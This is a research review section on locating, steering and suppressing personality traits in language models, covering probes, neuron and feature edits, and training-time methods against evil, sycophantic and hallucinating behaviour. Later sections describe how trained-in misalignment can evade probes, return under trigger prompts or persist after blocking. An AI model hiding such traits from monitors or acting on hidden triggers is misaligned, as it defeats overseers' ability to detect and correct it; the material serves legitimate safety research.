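A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about a trait, but the model may not use that information when it writes. Suppose a neuron has the value 1 whenever the prompt asks for an extraverted reply and 0 otherwise, but all its output weights are zero. A probe can read the requested trait from this neuron perfectly. But the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream, so zeroing its value or multiplying it by a hundred does not change the reply.

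Neurons that don't carry the trait can still pass some tests of control. In the toy model below, each neuron adds its value times a fixed weight to a score for outgoing replies. The total score is 4 after an extraverted prompt and 2 after an introverted one. The last three columns show how the score changes when a researcher edits one neuron after an extraverted prompt.

| Neuron | Value, extraverted prompt | Value, introverted prompt | Weight | Set to zero | Raise by 1 | Swap in the introverted value |
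|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrier | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Dormant | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

A probe would find the copy and the carrier. Zeroing would find the carrier and the constant neuron, and raising would find every neuron except the copy. The swap would find only the carrier, the one neuron that makes the two kinds of reply differ. Yavuz's capital neurons behaved like the constant neuron, and some neurons in the Neuron Persona Library may resemble the dormant one.

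### What a located part should pass

A part is necessary for a trait if removing the part's contribution weakens the trait. It is sufficient if putting its usual values into a neutral conversation produces the trait. Swapping a neuron's values between conversations can test both, depending on which conversation supplies the values, and it keeps the neuron within its normal range.

A part can fail the test of necessity and still help control the trait. If two neurons carry the same signal and a later layer uses whichever is larger, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both removes the trait. Researchers therefore need to test groups of neurons as well as single ones.

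The effect should also be specific. An edit that makes a model more extraverted should leave its neuroticism and its arithmetic ability mostly unchanged. This test needs some judgement, since a drop in performance, such as the neurotic model's extra mistakes, may be part of the trait.

Another check compares the selected neurons with random ones. If zeroing 700 selected neurons lowers an extraversion score by 20 points, and zeroing 700 random neurons from the same layers lowers it by 15, most of the effect comes from damaging the network. Selected neurons also tend to have larger activations than random ones, so a fair comparison matches the total change in activation as well as the number of neurons.

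Finally, the effect should transfer to new prompts and situations. A search that uses only questions about parties may find neurons tied to parties rather than the trait. Those neurons would pass every other test on those questions but have no effect when someone asks the model how it would run a meeting.

### Traits are easy to read

Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, measured how readable personality is at each layer of 11 open models. They told the models to answer questions in a neurotic, extraverted or agreeable way and trained a linear probe at each layer to identify which instruction the model had received. Their score is the amount by which the model's state $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

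$$I = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

Uncertainty here is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to the right label. The published formula uses base-2 logarithms, but the reported scores match natural logarithms. Guessing among three equally common labels gives an uncertainty of about 1.10. If the probe always assigned the right label a probability of 0.9, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.11 and the score 0.99.

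In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the score averaged 0.42 over the first four layers and 0.88 over the next four. From layer 12 on, it was about 1.10, the maximum. Every model scored at least 1.04 in its last layers.

These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the prompt named the personality. A probe can succeed if the model merely stores the instruction, as the copy neuron does. Base models also scored nearly as high as their chat versions.

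Ju and colleagues then used the probes to edit the model. At each layer and for each new token, they pushed the state $h$ along the probe's weights $w$ until the probe gave the target trait a chosen probability $p$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - b - w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert} \cdot \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $b$ is the probe's constant. Suppose $w$ has length 2 and the probe's current score, $w \cdot h + b$, is −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. A probability of 90% requires a score of 2.2, so the score must rise by 5.2 and the push has length 5.2 / 2 = 2.6.

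The edit changes the probe's output to the target trait, regardless of what the model then writes. In the test, the prompt specified one trait and the edit targeted another, and a separate classifier labelled the replies. On Llama 3.1 8B Base, the edit succeeded 44% of the time on average across the six possible conversions. But it turned neurotic replies into agreeable ones less than 4% of the time in each of the three models tested.

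Ju and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the distance between these two traits in the middle layers, where extraversion lies between them. Distance alone can't explain it, because the distance is the same in both directions. The reverse conversion worked 45% of the time in Llama 2 7B Chat and 49% in Llama 3.1 8B Base. An agreeable tone may be easier to remove than an anxious one. The original instruction also stayed in the prompt, so attention heads could keep copying it into the residual stream after each edit.

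### Moving the probe without moving the answer

Ju and colleagues edited the whole hidden state. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, edited selected neurons and compared the effect on a probe with the effect on the model's answer. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the 60 statements of the BFI-2, a Big Five questionnaire, and asked it to name the trait each statement measures. This task tests whether the model recognises extraversion, not whether it is extraverted.

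To find neurons for a trait, the researchers ranked the statements by each neuron's value and measured how near the top the statements about that trait came. Their measure, average precision, is the share of the list that is relevant down to each relevant statement, averaged over all the relevant statements. If there are two relevant statements, in first and third place, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and their average is 0.83. A neuron scores 1 if all the relevant statements rank above the others.

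The researchers then set the target trait's neurons to the 99th percentile of their values and the original trait's neurons to the 1st. Editing the top 30% of neurons in layer 16 changed the probe's prediction to the target trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits, and rarely to any other trait. Most of this precision came from raising the target's neurons. When the researchers only suppressed the original trait's neurons, the probe's predictions were spread across the remaining traits.

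The same kind of edit in layer 16 had almost no effect on the trait that the model named. To change its answers, Harada and Hamada had to edit the top 30% of neurons in the entire network, about 138,000 neurons. Even then, the success rate reached only about 50% for extraversion, the best trait. Conscientiousness and openness barely responded, and attempts to induce agreeableness or neuroticism often produced the answer "Extraversion" instead.

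The strong effect on the probe is expected, since the edited neurons write into the residual stream that the probe reads, and the researchers chose neurons whose values separate the same statements that the probe learned to separate. The model's answer depends on many later steps, which can make no use of the change or outweigh it. Harada and Hamada also suggest that other parts of the network compensate for the edit.

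The drift towards extraversion makes the one clear success harder to interpret. If disturbing the network in almost any way makes it more likely to answer "Extraversion", then the extraversion neurons will seem the most effective even if they have no special control over the trait. Harada and Hamada instead point out that the extraversion neurons overlap more with those of other traits. Editing the same number of random neurons could help decide between these explanations, but they don't report such a test.

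Neuron sets this large cannot be fully separate. Five sets of 30% add up to 150% of the network, so some neurons must belong to more than one. The top 10% for each trait overlapped little, but partly because a neuron that ranks extraversion statements first must rank the others lower. Even a network with no trait neurons would have a top 30%. The same 60 statements were used to choose the neurons and to test them, so it is unclear whether the effect transfers to new statements.

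### From correlation to behaviour in new situations

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) made transfer central to *From Representations to Behaviors*. They studied sparse autoencoder features in the same Llama model as Courtis and Hu. For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions, with both reactions in a pair responding to the same situation. In one pair, someone stuck in traffic before an important meeting either feels that nothing will ever go right or stays positive and looks for a solution. Because the situation is the same, a feature for traffic should be equally active in both reactions.

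A feature became a candidate if it was active in at least 80 more of the 500 reactions at one end of the trait than at the other, and in at least a fifth of the reactions at one end. The researchers then steered the model with each candidate to see whether its answers changed.

Many candidate features, like the copy neuron, correlated with a trait but did not appear to control it. One feature was active in 88.4% of highly conscientious reactions and 9.6% of careless ones. Yet the model said it would "remain calm and focused" in a complex situation whether this feature was pushed strongly up or strongly down. A feature for extraversion had a similar difference in activity (93.4% and 25.8%), but steering it changed the answer from being kind and respectful to being full of energy.

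Three psychologists reviewed the steered answers for 723 candidate features and accepted 138 features, or 19%. A language model judging the same answers accepted 286, including 103 of the psychologists' 138. Relying on the model alone would have let through 183 features that the psychologists rejected.

The researchers kept one feature per trait and tested it on TRAIT, a set of everyday situations in which the model gives advice by choosing an option. The trait score is the share of valid answers in which the model chose an option typical of the high end of the trait. An answer was invalid if it was incoherent or had no clear choice. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is the result of trying to raise the trait and the second is the result of trying to lower it.

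| Method | Extraversion score | Valid answers | Neuroticism score | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.45 | 98% | 0.21 | 96% |
| One selected feature | 0.66 / 0.40 | 99% / 97% | 0.44 / 0.10 | 96% / 94% |
| Difference of means | 0.30 / 0.14 | 92% / 86% | 0.93 / 0.13 | 14% / 28% |
| Persona in the prompt | 0.57 / 0.21 | 99% / 98% | 0.22 / 0.13 | 97% / 98% |

The score of 0.93 for neuroticism comes from only the 14% of answers that still made sense, so on its own it makes control look better than it was. The comparison may be unfair to the difference of means, however, because the researchers applied that method at the layer where they had found the feature, and it might work better at another layer.

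In this test of transfer, the selected features clearly moved extraversion and neuroticism in both directions. They moved openness only from 0.52 to 0.54 in one direction and left it at 0.52 in the other. The prompt lowered extraversion further than the feature did.

A second test used SocialEval, which measures interpersonal skills through short social scripts. Raising extraversion improved expressive skill but made the model worse at managing details. Raising neuroticism weakened rule following but improved creative skill and the capacity for social warmth. Zhang and colleagues regard these trade-offs as consistent with research on human personality, and therefore as evidence that the features represent real traits.

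A match with human personality research is good evidence that the features affect more than a few typical words. But that research is large enough to offer a parallel for many patterns, so predictions written down beforehand would be more convincing. Changes in other skills also count here as evidence that the features control the trait, while most neuron studies treat such changes as damage.

### Does the map change with the subject?

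Wei and colleagues' separate neuron lists for 30 topics suggest that the neurons carrying a trait change at least partly with the topic, so a single fixed map of the trait wouldn't fully apply to every conversation. To compare the lists, they turned each into a long vector of activation probabilities, with zeros for unlisted neurons, and compressed the vectors with principal component analysis. The largest distance between two topics within a single trait was about as large as the distance between different traits. Similar topics lay close together, so the variation wasn't just noise.

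The method exaggerates the differences between topics, though. A neuron whose activation probability differs by 10.1 points between extraverted and introverted replies about music, and by 9.9 points in replies about work, does nearly the same thing in both. But only the first difference passes the cutoff, so the neuron enters the music vector with its full activation probability, perhaps 0.6, and the work vector as a zero. The researchers also compared the largest distance within a trait, which is a poor guide to the distance between a typical pair of topics.

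Some of the variation may come from vocabulary. Suppose a neuron that responds to concerts is active on 30% of tokens in extraverted replies about music, 5% in introverted ones, and equally often in both on the other 29 topics. Its difference is 25 points for music but averages less than one point over all 30 topics, so a search within music would find it but a search across all topics would miss it. A neuron with a difference of 12 points on every topic would appear in both searches. A useful map would separate neurons that express the trait on every topic from those that express it on only one, because the first group are better candidates for carrying the trait itself.

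Wei and colleagues used the topic lists for steering in a method called IRIS. It compares the model's activations on a new question with each topic's vector and gives more weight to similar topics. Slightly simplified, a neuron on the lists for the desired trait gets the new value

$$a' = a + \gamma\, a_{95} \sum_t q_t\, f(\delta_t), \qquad q_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_u \exp(s_u)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the cosine similarity with topic $t$, $q_t$ is the topic's weight, and the first sum covers the topics whose lists include the neuron. The other symbols mean the same as in NPTI, which uses one list for every question.

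With LLaMA-3-8B, IRIS scored 9.59 on PersonalityBench and NPTI scored 9.43. On the researchers' new test, IRIS scored 9.26 and NPTI scored 9.09. The gain on PersonalityBench came mainly from openness, while agreeableness and conscientiousness got slightly worse. A fixed list of neurons therefore provides most of the control, even if it describes the trait incompletely.

It is also unclear whether the gain comes from choosing the right topics. The researchers compared the weights with labels from a separate topic classifier. The classifier's topic was among the two with the highest weights in 6–27% of cases, depending on the trait and test, while random guessing would give about 7%. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so under the formula above no topic can have more than about seven times the weight of another. If the similarities were all between 0.3 and 0.6, the largest weight would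 be only 1.35 times the smallest. So IRIS may work mostly by pooling 30 lists, which gives an advantage to neurons that appear on many of them. Running it with randomly chosen topics would test this.

The same steering also produced different amounts of a trait on different subjects. Neuroticism was unusually weak in answers to questions about history and nostalgia, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the calming effect of factual topics. Each trait had only three questions per topic, so individual results like this are uncertain. Still, an average over all topics can hide situations where an edit fails.

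### Does control require localisation?

Research on editing facts has cast doubt on the natural assumption that someone who wants to change a model's behaviour should first find where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a method called causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

For example, GPT-J completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

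$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.47, their tracing effect would be about 0.5, which suggests that they carry much of the fact.

The researchers then replaced each fact with a false one by changing $W_2$ in a single layer. If localisation showed where to edit, edits would work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. But at layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and it was near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

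The edits were over 96% successful on average in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and for tasks such as erasing a fact. In those tests, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still raised the share explained by at most 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has gathered in other layers. The same would apply to a trait. Suppose layers 12 to 14 together add 3 to a model's extraversion reading. Subtracting 5 at layer 20 would make the model introverted, although layer 20 had no part in making it extraverted. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited part normally produces the behaviour, or that it is the best place to intervene.

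Later experiments on traits and misalignment partly support this. In both OpenAI's search for persona features and the repair with 17 attention heads, the parts that training had changed most were often not the most useful to edit. By contrast, steering Izawa and colleagues' three heads usually worked better than steering the whole stream.

Whether a search helps with control may depend on what it measures. Causal tracing locates information, and comparing models before and after training locates changes. Izawa and colleagues' head scores come much closer to measuring where steering will work, because they count only the part of a head's output that lies along the steering direction.

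Controlling a trait doesn't require locating neurons. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning and a detailed prompt did about as well as NPTI, which first requires finding thousands of neurons. Locating neurons can make control more adjustable or reduce its side effects, but researchers have to demonstrate those benefits separately for each method.

### Explanation and assurance

Explaining a trait, unlike controlling it, requires localisation. The explanation must identify the parts that make the model extraverted in ordinary use, and pushing a part until the model changes is not enough to show this. The swap test is better suited, along with tests of groups of parts that might include backups. A correct explanation can still be of little use for control, for instance if the trait depends on thousands of small contributions that nobody can adjust separately.

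Assurance, meaning good grounds to believe that a trait won't appear where nobody has tested for it, is even harder to establish. Suppose one group of neurons makes a model flatter users in ordinary conversation and another does so only when the user mentions fishing. Suppressing the first group removes the flattery from every ordinary test. That is enough to control ordinary conversations, but ruling out flattery requires finding the second group too. The researcher therefore needs evidence that the rest of the network can't produce the trait, as well as evidence that the located parts can. To get it, the researcher has to disable the located parts and then try to bring out the trait in as many situations as possible.

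A developer might want only a probe that warns when the trait appears. This requires neither control nor a full explanation, but it matters which kind of neuron the probe reads. Suppose it reads the copy neuron. Because the copy has no effect on the loss, later fine-tuning can change how the model represents the trait without updating the copy. The model could then become more flattering while the probe's reading stays the same.

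## Can internal knowledge make fine-tuning more predictable?

Researchers can also use a trait's direction, or the attention heads behind it, during fine-tuning. They might predict which traits a dataset will change, or block an unwanted change while the model learns everything else. Blocking has worked in some experiments, but the model often learned less of what it was supposed to.

### Screening the training data

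A developer with a direction $v$ for flattery can check the training data before using it. The original model reads each prompt $x$ twice, once with the training reply $y$ and once with the reply $y_0$ that it would have written itself. If $h$ is the residual stream averaged over the reply and $v$ has length 1, the score for the example is

$$s = \big(h(x, y) - h(x, y_0)\big) \cdot v$$

Suppose the training reply has a flattery reading of 3.0 and the model's own reply has 0.5. The score is the difference, 2.5, so the example is more flattering than what the model would normally write. If a user begs for praise and both replies have a reading of 3.0, the score is zero because the model already flatters in that situation. The developer can remove examples with high scores, or average the scores to predict how training on the whole dataset will change the trait.

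The score measures how strongly the model represents a reply as flattering, which may not predict how training on that reply would change the model. Vetter and colleagues collected the web documents that most strongly activated features for misalignment, but fine-tuning on them did not reliably make a model misaligned.

A gradient comes closer to measuring the effect of training, because it gives the direction in which a training step would push the activations. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, calculated the cosine between this push and a trait's direction:

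$$C = \cos\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h},\ v\right)$$

A positive value means training pushes the model towards the trait. For the "evil" trait, the average value in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.0122 on replies full of cruel and manipulative advice. The average was also positive for four other traits in that model and for "evil" in three other models.

Sycophancy was an exception. The sycophantic data had a slightly negative value (−0.0013), yet the model trained on it scored 94 out of 100 for sycophancy. The data that taught Qwen3-4B to make things up also had a negative value, and the trained model scored 99 for hallucination. A developer who rejected only datasets with positive values would have accepted both.

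Gradients can also wrongly flag harmless data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured how far the first training step would move Qwen2.5-14B towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. Insecure code would move it about 7% further than the same code presented as educational. But harmless chat data pointed towards misaligned answers more strongly than insecure code did (cosine 0.0233 compared with 0.0192).

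Nadaf's measure was better at predicting which questions a given dataset would affect most. Its correlation with the actual changes was between 0.77 and 0.80, even after 375 training steps. That could help a developer choose what to test after training, but not which dataset to avoid. Both studies used gradients, so the simpler projection score still has to be tested separately.

### Steering towards the unwanted trait

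Preventative steering adds the direction of an unwanted trait to the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, then removes it when training is over. If $\epsilon$ is the strength, the model trains with

$$\tilde{h} = h + \epsilon v$$

Using a vector to steer a model toward flattery during fine-tuning can reduce how much flattery it learns. Suppose the model has a flattery reading of 1 and needs a reading of 5 to match the training replies. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the reading by 4. If the vector supplies 3 of those points, the weights only have to learn the last one, and the model ends up at 2 once the vector is removed. If the vector adds 6, the reading overshoots to 7 and training pushes it back down by 2. Without the vector, the model then ends up at −1, less flattering than it was at the start.

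Grant and colleagues saw signs of this overshoot in Qwen2.5-7B. At the strength they mainly used, adding the "evil" direction changed the average cosine from 0.0122 to −0.0214, so training now pushed against the trait. The vector also raised the loss on the training data. At lower strengths it reduced the loss, as would be expected if it supplied only part of the change that training on the data would otherwise produce.

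Steering at a single layer reduced the trained model's evil score from 91.7 to 33.3 out of 100. With milder training data, the score fell from 34.3 to 1.3. A random vector of the same length hardly helped, so the result depended on the vector's direction. Steering also worked on a model that was already evil, whose score after further training on the same bad data was 61 points lower with steering than without.

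To see what else steering kept the model from learning, the researchers put all the evil replies in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, but with steering it wrote only 50.8% that way. Much stronger steering reduced the evil score to 2.8, but steering that strong also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

Before training, the researchers used gradients to predict whether a vector for one trait would protect against another. The evil vector reversed the push towards both evil and sycophancy, while the sycophancy vector reversed only the push towards sycophancy. The trait scores after training matched this prediction.

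| Trait in the training data | No steering | Evil vector | Sycophancy vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 91.7 | 44.5 (strength 1.5) | 81.4 (strength 5) |
| Sycophancy | 94.1 | 59.2 (strength 5) | 56.2 (strength 1.5) |

The check makes fine-tuning more predictable, takes little compute and needs no trial training run, but it doesn't guarantee the result. Although the hallucination vector strongly reversed the push in Qwen2.5-7B, the trained model's hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

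### Side effects on refusals

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) also had limited success with hallucination. They trained three models on data that taught them to make things up, with and without steering, then tested them on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The table shows the results at the highest steering strength.

| Model | Hallucination score with steering | Successful harmful requests, no steering | Successful harmful requests, with steering |
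|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6 | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The models still made things up most of the time, but they refused far more harmful requests. Most of the increase in refusals appeared at strengths of 1.25 or less, where all the hallucination scores were still above 96. Tang and colleagues suggest that the direction is partly entangled with refusal. This could happen if a model answers every question when it makes things up, but sometimes declines when it doesn't.

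Training on the hallucination data also weakened refusals. Without steering, 61% of harmful requests succeeded against Llama after training on this data, compared with 8% after training on sycophantic data. Steering may have mainly prevented that damage.

Here the side effect was welcome, but the results for sycophancy were mixed. Steering Qwen2.5-14B against sycophancy raised its compliance with unsafe prompts from 42% to 59% on one test but lowered its score for harmful answers from 67% to 61% on another. Scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, changed by no more than 2.1 points in any series of runs, so a developer who checked only knowledge would have missed both effects. The researchers trained each model only once at each strength, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

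### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the trait's direction during training instead of adding it. It can remove several directions at once. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the stream becomes

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h$$

When the developer removes only one direction during training, its reading is zero at every token, so changes in the weights cannot lower the loss by raising that reading at the edited layer. After training, the developer stops removing the direction and uses the new weights as they are.

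Nadaf used this approach against emergent misalignment. To find the directions, he had the original model read the same reply after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Any difference in the activations on the reply therefore came from the description of the speaker. He did this for four subjects, including code and sports, and kept four directions for each. The sets of directions had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical and random sets would score about 0.0008.

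Removing the shared directions while fine-tuning on bad examples reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero and made the answers more coherent. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results come from one model.

The model trained without the directions also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. This doesn't matter when the behaviour is giving bad advice, but in practice developers are trying to teach a model something useful. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that developers can always prevent misalignment by preventing learning, for example by setting the learning rate to zero.

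They therefore built nine training sets that each combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one set, the replies gave dangerous advice in French about extreme sports, and the model was supposed to learn only the French. On average across the nine sets, preventative steering was among the existing methods with the best trade-offs, while concept ablation was not.

Their own method did better on average than either, though the uncertainty is large. They first train a LoRA adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second. As in preventative steering, the unwanted trait is already supplied during training, so there is less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. A frozen adapter with random weights gave no protection.

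This method needs examples of the trait, but it doesn't require locating a direction, neuron or head. It also works when the original model cannot yet show the trait, as when the researchers wanted to keep a model from learning a cipher. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that locating a trait is the best way to keep it out of a model.

Concept ablation can also fail to remove what it targets. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested it on the traces that narrow training leaves on unrelated text. Throughout training, the researchers removed the average activation difference between the original and fine-tuned models at one middle layer. The traces weakened somewhat, but a substantial part remained in every model. Nadaf's result may have been stronger partly because he used several directions and three layers.

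### Where does a blocked trait go?

A common objection to all these methods is that a blocked trait may move to parts of the model that nobody is monitoring. If two internal routes lead to the same replies and the developer blocks one, training can strengthen the other. A probe on the blocked route would then miss the trait, even though the replies still show it.

Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on evil data while deleting the part of the gradient that lay along the evil direction, at every layer and every token. The model still scored 89.6 for evil, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. It therefore didn't need a direct push along that direction to acquire the trait.

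The sign of the push still mattered. The score was only 0.5 when the researchers forced the push to point away from evil. Forcing it to point towards evil produced a score of 97.7 even with normal training data, but also made replies much less coherent.

Nadaf found something similar when he removed his directions from the gradient of the weights. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% when he left them in. Neither experiment shows that the trait moved elsewhere, because changes in other directions could still have shifted the activations along the original one.

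The trained models in Grant and colleagues' study provide better evidence that readings along a direction can be misleading. The researchers also tested inoculation prompting, which puts a prompt asking for the trait before the training examples and leaves it out after training. The table compares each model's reading along the evil direction with the original model's.

| Training on evil data | Change in reading | Evil score |
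|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +5.7 | 91.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | +2.2 | 31.6 |
| Preventative steering | −7.0 | 33.3 |

The steered model's replies scored 33.3 for evil, compared with zero for a model trained briefly on normal data, even though its reading suggested it was less evil than the original. The two protected models behaved about equally badly, but their readings had moved in opposite directions. Preventative steering probably lowers the reading because the weights learn to compensate for the added vector. A direction used in training is therefore a poor independent check on the result. The developer needs to test the model's replies and could also look for a new direction in the trained model.

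A trait can also return to the same directions in a model's activity that a researcher has cleared. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights of finished models, and none removed the misalignment. In the clearest case, it came back as easily as in an unedited model, and about 97% of the activity that carried it was again within the directions he had cleared. A probe on those directions would have detected its return.

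Removing a misalignment direction can increase misalignment if the direction comes from a model fine-tuned on different data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports an experiment on a version of Olmo-3.1-32B that became misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Removing that version's own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment, but removing a direction taken from a version trained on insecure code increased it.

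The trait may also survive only under certain prompts, as in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with conditional misalignment. Riché and colleagues found that after inoculation prompting, instructions such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" could bring back the behaviour they were meant to prevent. They found no such triggers in three experiments with the basic version of their adapter method. In two of those experiments, an automated search for harmful prompts also found none that worked better on the trained model than on the original. The researchers call this weak evidence because a search can miss triggers.

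### Training only selected heads

Freezing most of the model limits where training can store a trait. Supervised Pinpoint Tuning, a 2024 method for reducing sycophancy, looks for the attention heads that most affect sycophancy and fine-tunes only those.

Fine-tuning can be limited to very few weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the matrices that form an attention head's queries and write its output contain about a million weights in total. Training these matrices in three heads would change about 0.04% of the model's weights, and a developer would know exactly which ones to inspect or restore.

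It's harder to know which behaviours those weights affect. The three heads that Izawa and colleagues identified in this model were involved in all six traits tested, so training them to reduce sycophancy could also change the other five. The trained heads would also pass different input to the frozen parts of the model, so activations there could change too.

The heads that show a trait most clearly may not be the best ones to train, just as Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact did not show where to edit it. A good test would compare training the selected heads with training an equal number of random heads, using the same data and stopping when sycophancy had fallen by the same amount. If training the selected heads caused fewer side effects, locating them would have been worth the effort.

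Training fewer parameters might increase unwanted generalisation. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, the smallest adapter produced the most misalignment, though this pattern did not hold for every model and dataset. Training only a few attention heads could have the same problem.

### Separate adapters for separate traits

A developer can also make traits adjustable without first locating them. *Persona Cartography* (2026) trains LoRA adapters that raise or lower the Big Five traits, in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The developer can then set the strength $\alpha_k$ of each adapter and add them to the original weights:

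$$W' = W + \sum_k \alpha_k B_k A_k$$

For example, a developer might use the extraversion adapter at full strength and the neuroticism adapter at −0.5, which should make the model more outgoing and calmer. Sun and colleagues had combined weight differences in a similar way.

The researchers trained the adapters with a version of Maiya and colleagues' method. Their main change was to have the teacher model write both the preferred and the rejected replies, which helped the adapters for the two ends of a trait change the model in opposite directions.

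Increasing an adapter's strength changed its trait fairly steadily, and the effects of several adapters roughly added up. At moderate strengths, the models also kept their scores on standard tests of ability. This makes the result of a new combination of adapters easier to predict than that of a new training run.

The adjustments are not fully independent, though. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers combined an adapter that raises extraversion with one that lowers conscientiousness. Each trait ended up close to where its own adapter alone had put it, but the changes in the other three traits were harder to predict.

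Changing a trait also affected safety. Higher agreeableness made the model resist more jailbreaks but also refuse more harmless requests. Raising conscientiousness as well kept much of the protection with few extra refusals, so a combination of traits can work better than either one alone.

Some of the changes came from the training recipe. As a control, the researchers trained an adapter with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. It changed how often the model apologised when a user wrongly said it had made a mistake, almost as much as the adapter for higher agreeableness did. Part of a trait's apparent effect may therefore come from how the adapter was made, and a developer can only detect this by training a control.
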